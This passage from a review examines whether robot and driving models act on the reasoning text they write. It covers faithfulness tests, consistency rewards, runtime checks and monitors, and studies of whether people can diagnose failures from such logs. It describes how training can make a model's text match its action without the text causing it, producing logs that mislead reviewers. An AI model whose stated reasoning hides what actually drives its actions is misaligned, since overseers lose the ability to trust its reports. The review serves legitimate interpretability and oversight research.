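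In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the robot's text but kept the instruction the same, in 100 episodes with altered lighting, textures and surrounding objects. The robot succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 91% with the stated action reversed, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. All of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

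The edits changed the robot's gripper command in 19% to 27% of the edited steps, but the changes did not follow the meaning of the new text. Reversing the stated action changed the command less often than gibberish did.

Karnik and colleagues also compared what the robot wrote with what its gripper did next. When it wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and barely moved in the remaining 76%. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, since a robot can plan to grasp a cup while its arm is still on the way, but this explains the opposite movements less well.

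Whether the instruction is correct explains much of the difference between the two studies. The text adds little when the robot can work out what to do from a correct instruction and the image, but it becomes the only source of the real goal when the instruction is wrong. Earlier measurements by Trinh and colleagues fit this explanation. With a correct instruction, wrong object names in the text lowered performance by 19 points on the tasks that share one scene, but by only 3 to 6 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the general form of the task reveals more about what to do.

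This only partly resolves the disagreement. Averaged over the four sets, wrong object names lowered scores by about eight points in Trinh and colleagues' tests, while Karnik and colleagues' results make a drop of more than five points unlikely. The two groups used different edits and different versions of the tasks, which may explain the rest.

### Cutting the text short

Duan and colleagues use another measure, which they call action faithfulness. They stop the model after the first *i* parts of its text, force it to act, and compare that action *A*ᵢ with the action *A* that follows the complete text:

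AFᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁

This adds up the differences across all the numbers that make up an action. A large value is meant to show that the action depends on the missing parts of the text.

They measured it over 1,000 steps of simulated robot-arm tasks. The action shifted little when the model wrote nothing at all, and more when it wrote only part of the text. If the text produced the action, removing all of it should cause a large shift. Duan and colleagues think the shift was small because they built their model on OpenVLA, which had learned to act without text. The larger shifts after partial text are hard to interpret, since a half-finished text is unfamiliar to the model and could disturb the action whatever it contains. A paraphrase control like Manalu and colleagues', for example cutting a reworded text at the same point, would help to separate this effect from the effect of the content.

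The measure was a side test in a paper about speeding up the method. The original version took five seconds per step, which is very slow for a robot. Much of the text stays nearly the same from one step to the next (on average, only 8% of the plan changes), so Duan and colleagues reuse the previous step's text and generate the new parts in parallel. This cut the time to 2.2 seconds per step and raised the average success rate in simulation from 70% to 80%. A second version, which acts without waiting for the new text, took 0.7 seconds per step and succeeded 78% of the time.

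The first version scored about as well as the original on action faithfulness for most parts of the text, while the second generally scored lower. Both versions can act on text about an earlier image, so a log that pairs each action with the newest text could include text the model did not have when it acted.

### What carries over to a strict text bottleneck

None of these models has a strict text bottleneck, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about an agent like VIPER. Alpamayo-1.5 can plan much the same path without its text because it still has the cameras. Without its description, VIPER would have no information about the current view except what it could infer from its past actions and the list of possible actions.

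Some results suggest that text has more influence when the model has fewer other sources of information. Chembu and colleagues also tested OpenREAD, another driving model, which ignored the inserted text while it had the cameras. It began to follow the text when they masked the cameras, and followed it more closely when they also masked the car's past motion. This result comes from one scene, but it agrees with what Trinh and colleagues found when the text was the robot's only source of information about the goal.

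Even without the image, an agent can bypass its text description by relying on other inputs. Song and colleagues' model drove well from its speed, recent positions and navigation goal. A household agent has a goal, past actions and often a list of possible actions, and one policy solved every unseen ALFWorld game using only that list.

A strict bottleneck also wouldn't prevent what happened with ORION, whose path changed as much when given shuffled words as when given a coherent sentence. A language model that chooses actions from descriptions could respond to a familiar phrase rather than to the description's content. Besides swapping in a description of another room, researchers could test for this by rewording the description, and by changing one fact in it after writing down which action the change should produce.

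The kind of text being edited also matters, because driving models write down a decision, while VIPER describes the scene. An Alpamayo model that reads "nudge right" only has to carry out the instruction. If someone adds a potato to VIPER's description, Mistral-7B has to recognise that the potato is relevant to the goal and choose to pick it up. A model could pass the first kind of test and fail the second, so even strong evidence that driving models follow their written decisions would not show that a household agent reasons correctly from a scene description.

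## Can training or runtime checks make the text and the action agree?

Developers have tried several ways to make a model act on what it writes. Some reward the model during training when its text and action match. Others generate several possible actions, check them against the text, and carry out one that fits. A more drastic option is to hide the image from the part of the model that chooses the action. Rewards and checks have made text and action agree more often, but agreement can rise even if the text has no more influence on the action than before.

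### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues first compared two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 driving scenes. An annotator looked at the camera image and the text from each version, then judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene. The researchers also measured which version planned a path closer to the human driver's.

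Reinforcement learning improved the car's sideways position most reliably where it had also improved the text. But the position also improved in cases where the earlier and later texts both misdescribed the scene, or where the annotator preferred the earlier text. The reward that *Alpamayo-R1* describes already covers both the quality of the reasoning and its agreement with the path, so rewarding both may not make the text and the position improve together.

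The check is weaker evidence that the model ignores its text, because a path can improve while the text rightly stays the same. For example, two paths can both carry out "slow down for the car ahead" while one brakes more like a human driver. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive.

### Five links from image to path

For their main experiment, Foutter and colleagues trained a planner that writes a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, and a manoeuvre from a fixed list. It then outputs 24 points that mark the car's path over the next six seconds. They defined five links that should hold if the text leads to the path.

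| Link | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|
| Image to description | The description mentions a pedestrian who isn't there |
| Description to justification | The justification relies on a red light, but the description mentions a green one |
| Justification to manoeuvre | The justification argues for stopping, but the manoeuvre is to overtake |
| Manoeuvre to path | The manoeuvre is a right turn, but the path goes straight |
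| Justification to path | The justification has the car slowing to a stop, but the car speeds up |

Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent in 40,000 records. Half the records contained deliberate changes, such as a justification copied from another scene. Foutter and colleagues then fine-tuned a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, to predict these labels. This critic, Pinocchio, reached 87% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases).

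The labels don't test the link from description to justification as the paper defines it, because Gemini's instructions were to compare the justification with the image and ignore the description. The link from description to justification is the most relevant one for a text bottleneck, which is designed so that the decision follows from the description.

During reinforcement learning, the planner generates 16 answers for each scene, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The score is

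reward = −(path error) + Σ log *c*(link) + format score

Here *c*(link) is the probability the critic assigns to a link being consistent, and the format score penalises badly formed answers. Because of the logarithm, a single clear contradiction lowers the sum sharply. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5, but if one of them drops to 0.01, the sum is about −5.

### What the reward changed

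Foutter and colleagues trained several planners from the same starting point with different rewards, using American scenes for training and about 20,000 German scenes for testing. One of the alternative rewards was an ordinary VLM's score for how well the planner's answer matched a reference answer for the same scene.

| Consistent cases | Before reinforcement learning | Path accuracy only | Ordinary VLM as judge | Critic and path accuracy |
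|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification (judged against the image) | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification to manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre to path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification to path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

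With the critic, all five links were consistent in 61% of cases, compared with 43% when only path accuracy counted and 28% before reinforcement learning. But the path error was 3.7% larger than with path accuracy alone, or roughly 15 centimetres.

Rewarding path accuracy alone raised consistency between text and action by 16 points, although the reward did not directly depend on the text. A planner that drives more like a person will more often act in ways that match sensible text, even if nothing inside the model connects its text to its actions.

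The critic beat the ordinary VLM by only four points on German test scenes and two on American ones. The critic did better on the two links that involve the path, and the ordinary VLM did better on the two that involve the image. Even with the critic, the path did not match the justification in 29% of cases.

### Gemini as both labeller and judge

Gemini generated the text that the planner first learned from, labelled the critic's training data, and scored the results in the table. A planner that learned to imitate Gemini could therefore score well even where Gemini was wrong.

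Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini with four human annotators, who labelled 100 records. Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link, excluding the 5 to 10 records per link on which the annotators split evenly. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa between Gemini and individual annotators averaged 0.39 to 0.72 across the links, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 between pairs of annotators. Gemini agreed with the annotators clearly less than they agreed with each other on only one link, the one that checks the justification against the image.

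This is reasonable support for Gemini's labels on those records. It is weaker evidence about the trained planner, because reinforcement learning can push a model towards outputs that its judge wrongly approves. Foutter and colleagues report no human ratings of the planner's output after training. Gemini's errors probably don't account for all of the 18-point gain over path accuracy alone, but they could account for all of the four-point lead over the ordinary VLM.

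### The hazard test

To test whether consistency helps in rare situations, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a fallen cyclist, to the images of 66 of the German scenes. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the edit. It scored whether the text identified the hazard and included a suitable response, whether the path was a sensible response, and whether the text and path were consistent in how they accounted for the hazard.

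The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of scenes:

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Consistent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trained with the ordinary VLM | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Trained for path accuracy only | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The headline result is that training with the critic made the model 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo-1.5. The rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or five scenes and three, and a difference of two scenes could easily be chance. The model's lead in path responses is larger, but Alpamayo-1.5 is a different model with different training. The planner trained only for path accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the model trained with the critic leads it by 21 to 16.

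The table also contains evidence that the text does not control the path. The critic-trained planner's path reacted sensibly in 21 scenes, but its text fully identified the hazard in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the car responded to a hazard that the text missed or described only vaguely, and the image may have affected the path directly.

Foutter and colleagues treat the test as a rough indication because none of the models had trained on AI-generated images. They tuned Gemini's instructions on separate scenes that people had scored, but do not report how often Gemini agreed with those people.

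### Matching text that didn't cause the action

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every consistency check and still compute its action without using the text. Suppose the planner works out from the image that it will brake, but writes that it will keep its speed. Training can remove the contradiction by changing either the path or the text, and both changes earn the same consistency reward. If the text changes, the log will look better but still won't show what caused the braking. Overwriting the text before and after training, as in the tests by Manalu and colleagues, would show which had changed, but Foutter and colleagues report no such test.

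Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, avoided this problem by training the movements to match the text without changing how the model writes it. Their robot-arm model writes how far the gripper should move and turn, whether it should open or close, and where it should end up in the camera image. An action generator then refines random noise into eight movements. In the final stage of training, the researchers froze the model and trained only a small network that picks the starting noise. They rewarded this network when the movements matched the text and when a predicted future image showed the gripper in the stated place.

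The gripper's state matched the text in 92% of cases after this training, up from 70%, and the average position error fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres. Success rates rose less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on one set of tasks and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another. With about 500 trials in each set, both gains could be due to chance.

The text used in this stage came from demonstrations, and its numbers described how the demonstrator's gripper had moved. Rewarding a match with the text therefore also rewarded copying the demonstrator, so the better agreement is partly better imitation.

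Correcting the model's text during a run gives better evidence that the text matters. When GPT-5.6 Sol did this, success at inserting a flower rose from 26% to 66%. Without the extra training Zhang and colleagues used to make text and action agree, the same correction raised success from 24% to 52%. The text could therefore steer the robot even without that training, which may have strengthened the effect. As with corrections by people, the new text may have supplied information that the model lacked.

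### Rewarding influence instead of agreement

Researchers can also reward the text's influence directly. Foutter and colleagues tried two such rewards. One of them compares how probable the planner's path *a* is after its own text *z* with how probable the same path is after five texts that call for a different manoeuvre:

*p*(*a* | *o*, *z*) − average of *p*(*a* | *o*, *z*′)

One reward is high if replacing the text with a different one would make the original path much less likely. The other compares the path's probability with and without the text.

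Neither reward improved consistency much. With the swap reward, all five links held in 43.9% of cases, almost the same as with path accuracy alone. With the other reward, they held in 25.0% of cases, fewer than before reinforcement learning.

The rewards may still have achieved their own aim, because Foutter and colleagues scored these planners on whether text and path agreed, not on how far the path moved when someone edited the text. The planner trained with the swap reward could depend on its text more than the critic-trained planner. It could also have earned the reward by becoming less certain after any unfamiliar text, much as ORION reacted to shuffled words.

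Rewarding influence also risks encouraging a model to follow bad reasoning. *CRoS* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, limits this risk by giving the bonus only when the final answer is correct. The bonus is larger when the correct answer depends more on the written reasoning. A driving model has no single correct path, so its developers would need to decide how good a path must be to receive the bonus.

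### Checking actions before the robot moves

Developers can leave the model unchanged and check its actions while it runs. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated robot arm that writes a plan, notes what it has finished, and states the next step. The researchers found that the plan was usually right and that most failures came from the movements. For example, the robot might grasp the cream cheese after writing that it needs to pick up the soup.

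Their method, called SEAL, has three stages:

1. The model generates ten candidate sequences of movements for the written step.
2. Ten copies of the simulator run the candidates to see how each one ends.
3. GPT-4o compares images of the outcome with the written step and answers whether the robot achieved it. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

The table shows success rates for the same model with and without the check, after training on the largest of three datasets.

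| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Different names for the objects | 81% | 91% |
| Added or replaced objects | 91% | 98% |
| New camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

Each figure comes from at least 500 trials, so the larger gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The check helps only if at least one candidate is good. With the smallest training set, success on new combinations fell from 18% to 16%.

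These gains also depend on perfect predictions, because Wu and colleagues predicted each outcome using exact copies of the simulated world, then continued from the end of the chosen simulation. They did not test the method on a real robot, which would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the room, and either could be wrong. Speed could also be a problem, because each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds.

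Selecting an action that matches the text does not show that the text caused it. Suppose the written plan is to grasp the soup, but the model ignores the plan and proposes grasping the soup half the time and the cheese half the time. If ten candidate actions are sampled independently, the chance that at least one grasps the soup is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The robot would then almost always do what it wrote, although the text had no effect on any of the candidates.

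The plan does influence the robot through the check. If someone changed "soup" to "cheese", GPT-4o would accept different candidates. A reader can therefore trust that the chosen action achieved the written step, if GPT-4o judged the images correctly. The reader still can't tell from the text why the model generated those ten candidates.

Part of the gain may come simply from looking ahead and discarding failures. A useful control would check the candidates against the original instruction instead of the written plan, but Wu and colleagues do not report one.

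Driving systems could treat a mismatch between text and action as a warning sign. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that compare a car's text with its planned path while it drives. It cites an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1. The path deviated 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when it did not. A change in the text could therefore be a useful alarm, but the result doesn't show that one caused the other, because a bad enough disturbance would alter both the text and the path.

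### Hiding the image from the action stage

A strict text bottleneck ties the action to the text by design. An attention mask can do the same inside a VLA by controlling which parts of the input each stage of the model can use. Researchers have built such masks, but the published examples from 2025 and 2026 appear to pass learned vectors to the action stage rather than readable text.

*Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) uses a mask to remove every direct connection from the images to the actions, so visual information has to pass through a small set of vectors. The mask is applied more and more often over the first 10,000 training steps, which gives the model time to adapt. In *World Tokens* (2026), the action generator likewise gets information from the images and the instruction only through a fixed set of learned vectors. Both designs guarantee a bottleneck, but it consists of vectors that a person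 can't read.

| Design | What the action stage receives about the current scene | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embodied chain-of-thought | Image and text | Only the text |
| *TacitVLA* | Image | No |
| *Pelican-VLA 0.5* and *World Tokens* | Learned vectors | No |
| VIPER | Written description, and probably a list of possible actions | Yes |

*VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks the connection between image and action in trained models, but only to test how much the actions depend on the image. Doing this to a model that writes text could show how well it acts on the text alone. The result would probably underestimate how well a model can act on text alone, because this one always had the image during training.

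A model may well neglect text when it also has the image. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model without instructions, and the model still succeeded on 44.6% of tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image usually revealed what to do.

In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse of a text bottleneck by hiding the text from the action stage and leaving the image. They trained three versions of a model on the same data. The first writes text and uses it to act. The second learns to write the same text, but its action stage never receives the text for the current step. The third never learns to write text.

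| Test | Text used for the action | Text hidden from the action | No text in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-arm tasks with altered conditions | 73.5% | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| Simulated driving | 52.3% | 52.5% | 46.4% |

Learning to write the text improved the model's actions, but reading the text made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues conclude that practice at writing improves the model's internal representation of the scene, which the action stage then uses. Reasoning training can therefore improve a model's performance even if the model doesn't act on any particular sentence it writes.

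TacitVLA is also an example of the limit that Foutter and colleagues describe. It doesn't need to write text before it acts on these tasks, but it could write text while the robot is already moving, which Lu and colleagues suggest might help with interpretability. The text and the action would come from the same internal representation, so they might often agree. But editing the text couldn't change the current action, because the action stage never receives the text.

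Text from earlier steps can still matter. In one task the robot has to press a button a certain number of times, and the current image doesn't show how many presses it has made. The two versions that kept a written record of past steps succeeded about 74% of the time, compared with 8% for the version without one.

Hiding the image while keeping readable text would make the text matter in the same way at every step. For household commands the cost in performance may be small, but it would be much higher for driving. Foutter and colleagues' ideal model is a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before it:

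*p*(description | image) × *p*(justification | description) × *p*(manoeuvre | justification) × *p*(path | manoeuvre)

If a planner followed this strictly, its last stage would have to draw a path from a phrase such as "lane keeping" without knowing where the lane bends. The text would need to describe the road's shape in numbers, much as Zhang and colleagues' model writes out the gripper's movements. Hiding the image only from the last stage would be easier, but it would guarantee only that the written manoeuvre controls the path. An earlier stage could still choose that manoeuvre from the image and write a justification unrelated to the choice.

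## Does reading the text help people find faults or predict what the agent will do?

Even if an agent acts on exactly what it writes, people may not be able to use the text. Accurate text has helped people find the cause of a robot's failure and predict an agent's next move, but people have also liked or trusted explanations that did not improve their judgement. None of the studies below tested people reading text from an agent with a strict text bottleneck, so they are indirect evidence about agents like VIPER.

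### Finding out why a robot failed

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 non-experts a simulated kitchen robot that was supposed to move an object from a table to a counter. Participants first saw only pictures of six failures and tried to identify the cause of each and a remedy. They then judged 12 more failures with one of four types of explanation or with none.

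When something blocked a robot's view of a milk carton, the shortest explanation was that the robot could not find the object. A longer one added that the object was hidden from view. Other versions also included the last action the robot had completed.

People who were told why the robot failed improved significantly more at identifying causes than people who received no explanation, a large difference of roughly 1.2 standard deviations. They also improved more than people who were told only which action had failed. Explanations that gave both the reason and the last completed action worked best, especially for faults inside the robot that the pictures didn't show.

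However, these explanations nearly gave participants the answer, because Das and colleagues wrote them knowing the true cause. VIPER's log, by contrast, contains only descriptions and actions, so the reader has to work out what went wrong. The experiment shows that people can use a correct diagnosis, which is easier than making one.

In a second study with 41 people, explanations written by a trained model helped people identify causes about as well as the scripted ones. The groups had only 12 to 15 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Das and colleagues also chose the best of ten trained models using the same office episodes they later showed participants, which probably made the model look more reliable than it would be on new failures.

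### Predicting what an agent will do

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move in a simulated search-and-rescue task, first without an explanation and then with one. To produce the explanations, the researchers approximated the agent's behaviour with a decision tree and had a language model put the relevant branch into words.

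These explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about four. Someone who would otherwise be right 40% of the time would be right about 73% of the time. Part of the gain could come from having a second try, since people always predicted first without an explanation. But they also had a second try with explanations based on samples of the agent's past states and actions, and the odds of a correct prediction were 14 times higher with these explanations than with the sample-based ones.

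Participants showed no significant preference for the explanations that helped them predict the agent's actions much better. In interviews, some acknowledged that the other explanations didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked them as much or more. When participants marked statements they thought were false, their marks had no significant relationship to where the false statements were.

Readers find it even harder to tell which part of a text mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the written reasoning of two language models on simple maths problems. For each question, participants saw one marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. The researchers had found the right answer by removing each sentence and letting the model continue. Participants were right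 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

In one example, the marked sentence gives the length of a sprint as 60 metres. The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, though a reader might well choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres. Without that remark, the model wrote a different sentence at that point.

This result is less damaging than it may seem, because changing one sentence may not change the final answer. A model can state the length of the sprint now or two sentences later and still solve the problem. Readers of a household agent's description would instead have to work out which object led to the action, and the goal would help them narrow it down. They could still make the same mistake of choosing the words that would have mattered to a person.

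### When a car gives the wrong explanation

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effect of wrong explanations when the driving is good. They showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, one explanation was accurate, another gave the right action but the wrong reason (braking for a cyclist), and the third got both wrong (merging right because of a cyclist).

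| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People rated the same driving lower when the accompanying text was wrong. When the stated action would have caused an accident, their confidence in the driving fell by a further 0.45 points. Each participant saw all three versions of a scene, which probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on an ordinary journey.

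Whether this loss of confidence is reasonable depends on how much the description influences the car's driving. If the car decides from its description, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist could affect what it does next. If the text has little influence on the path, as with the driving model ORION, we can infer much less from the same mistake about how the car will drive.

The participants could compare the text with the road, and most people know what a cyclist looks like, so the study doesn't show that people would catch errors from a log without images. Vague text can also prevent people from noticing errors, as Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tried to show in *A Transparency Paradox?* with 39 passengers in a virtual-reality driving simulator. On one ride, the explanations used general words such as "vehicle" and "road user". On the other two, they named exactly what the car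 had detected. One of the 22 explanations was wrong on one of these specific rides, and 12 of the 24 were wrong on the other.

| Average response | Vague | Specific, 1 error | Specific, 12 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses to report unease or confusion | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

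In a study by Omeiza and colleagues, passengers felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right. The study did not control how many perception errors the vague wording concealed, so it can't show that the wording hid a badly flawed system. But VIPER's phrase "and other objects" could also hide errors, because a reader can't call a missing potato a mistake if the text isn't presented as a complete list.

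### Trust without better judgement

Text can make people feel that they understand a system better. In a study of 128 people, Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added explanations written by a multimodal language model to visualisations that researchers use to explain AI decisions. On five-point scales, people's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. These self-ratings don't measure whether people actually understood the system better or could tell a good decision from a bad one.

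Robots can also gain trust by acknowledging mistakes. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people worked with a robot that failed repeatedly. They rated robots that showed awareness of their failures more highly than robots that didn't. An agent that writes about its own errors might benefit in the same way, even if it keeps making them.

The display that most improves trust may differ from the one that best helps people notice danger. Wang, He and colleagues (*From Awareness to Intent*, 2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator where the automated car sometimes failed without warning. Some drivers saw labelled boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both, and some saw neither. The boxes raised drivers' awareness of the situation the most, but the planned path increased trust the most. The analysis suggests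 that the displays helped drivers take over from the car by raising their awareness.

Drivers in this experiment could see the road, unlike someone reading only a text log, so they could notice a failure such as a missing box around a pedestrian.

Over-reliance means relying on a system when it is wrong. The other vehicle studies could not measure it because their cars always drove safely. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. They also note that explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments and increased it in others.

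### Testing readers of a strict text bottleneck

The closest existing work is a check on Guardian, a VLM that compares images from before and after a robot's action, describes them, and judges whether the action succeeded. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) had people annotate 300 of its written judgements. When Guardian was wrong, its first error was in its description of the images in 68% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in its reasoning in the rest. But the annotators used the images and the correct answers, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find these errors from the text alone.

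In the smallest experiment to test this, researchers would show people recorded failures from an agent like VIPER and ask why each one happened. Everyone would see the goal and the actions. One group would also see the images, a second would see the descriptions instead, and a third would see the descriptions with important words and image regions highlighted.

Researchers would need failures with a known cause, which rules out the potato and box episodes. They could create such failures by deleting an object from an accurate description, or by forcing a bad action after a good description. They would keep only the episodes where the agent succeeded once the change was undone.

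*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) provides a good answer format for testing whether people can find faults. The 70 participants watched a virtual agent fail to make coffee, then diagnosed the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that could have happened to it. The chance of guessing both correctly was one in 16. The researchers measured trust separately from correct diagnosis.

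The experiment could also pause some episodes and ask participants what the agent will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tells participants to guess the model's answer even if they think it is wrong. The same instruction would matter here, because people might otherwise name the sensible action instead of the likely one. Asking how confident they are would help detect over-reliance on the description. For example, people who saw only the description might confidently blame the reasoning module for missing a potato that the description had left out.

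The third group would have an unfair advantage over the second because the highlighted regions reveal parts of the image. Adding a fourth group that saw the same material with random highlights would test whether the attribution itself helped. If each person judged 12 episodes, about 30 people per group would probably be enough to detect a rise in correct diagnoses from 50% to 65%.

### Who reads all the descriptions?

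A plain description pipeline in ALFWorld takes about 21 steps per episode, so the 134 test episodes produce around 2,800 descriptions. Reading them at 15 seconds each would take nearly 12 hours. A robot that made a decision every two seconds would produce 1,800 descriptions an hour.

Language models could read these logs and pick out the steps that people should check. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of finding the error. The model either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), even frontier models very rarely located the right step on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Identifying the agent at fault is easier, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based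 Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, because a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. With only two modules to choose from, a model could blame the right one half the time by guessing.

Newer models often agree on where a run went wrong. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 find the step that caused the failure in 1,496 runs. Their valid answers were unanimous in 51% of runs and split two to one in 23%, and people reviewed the remaining 26%. Models that agree can still be wrong, but checking where they disagree is a practical way to choose which logs people should read.

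*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a benchmark in which adding the agents' inputs to logs of their outputs improved failure attribution by up to 76.5%. Developers can also have a model check each step against explicit rules, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes. With a rule that the agent should only pick up the kind of object named in the goal, this check would have flagged the tomato straight away.

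A model's summary of a log needs to be easy to check. For *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), researchers had a language model write a card on each failed run, citing a log entry for every claim and separating confirmed errors from suspected ones. A person can check the card by reading the cited entries instead of the whole log, but would not find errors that the model missed this way.

The best evidence from robotics comes from *Skeptic* (2026), which gave a language-model system a log of what each robot action had done. This raised average success from 70% to 81%, and to 87% when combined with a second change to the method and a record of where objects ended up. In one task, the system had concluded that the robot could not take a bowl from a cabinet. With the log, it tried approaching from a different angle, and success rose from 0% to 45%. VIPER's log is less useful for this kind of diagnosis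 because it doesn't record whether an action worked.

Guardian could supply some of that missing information, since it correctly identifies 76% of failed robot actions and 91% of successful ones. If 100 out of 1,000 actions failed, it would flag 76 of them and mistakenly flag 81 successful ones. A person would check 157 actions instead of 1,000, but would miss 24 failures. In many of the missed failures, the robot would probably have moved the right object but left it in the wrong place or state, since Guardian catches only 61% of failures of this kind.
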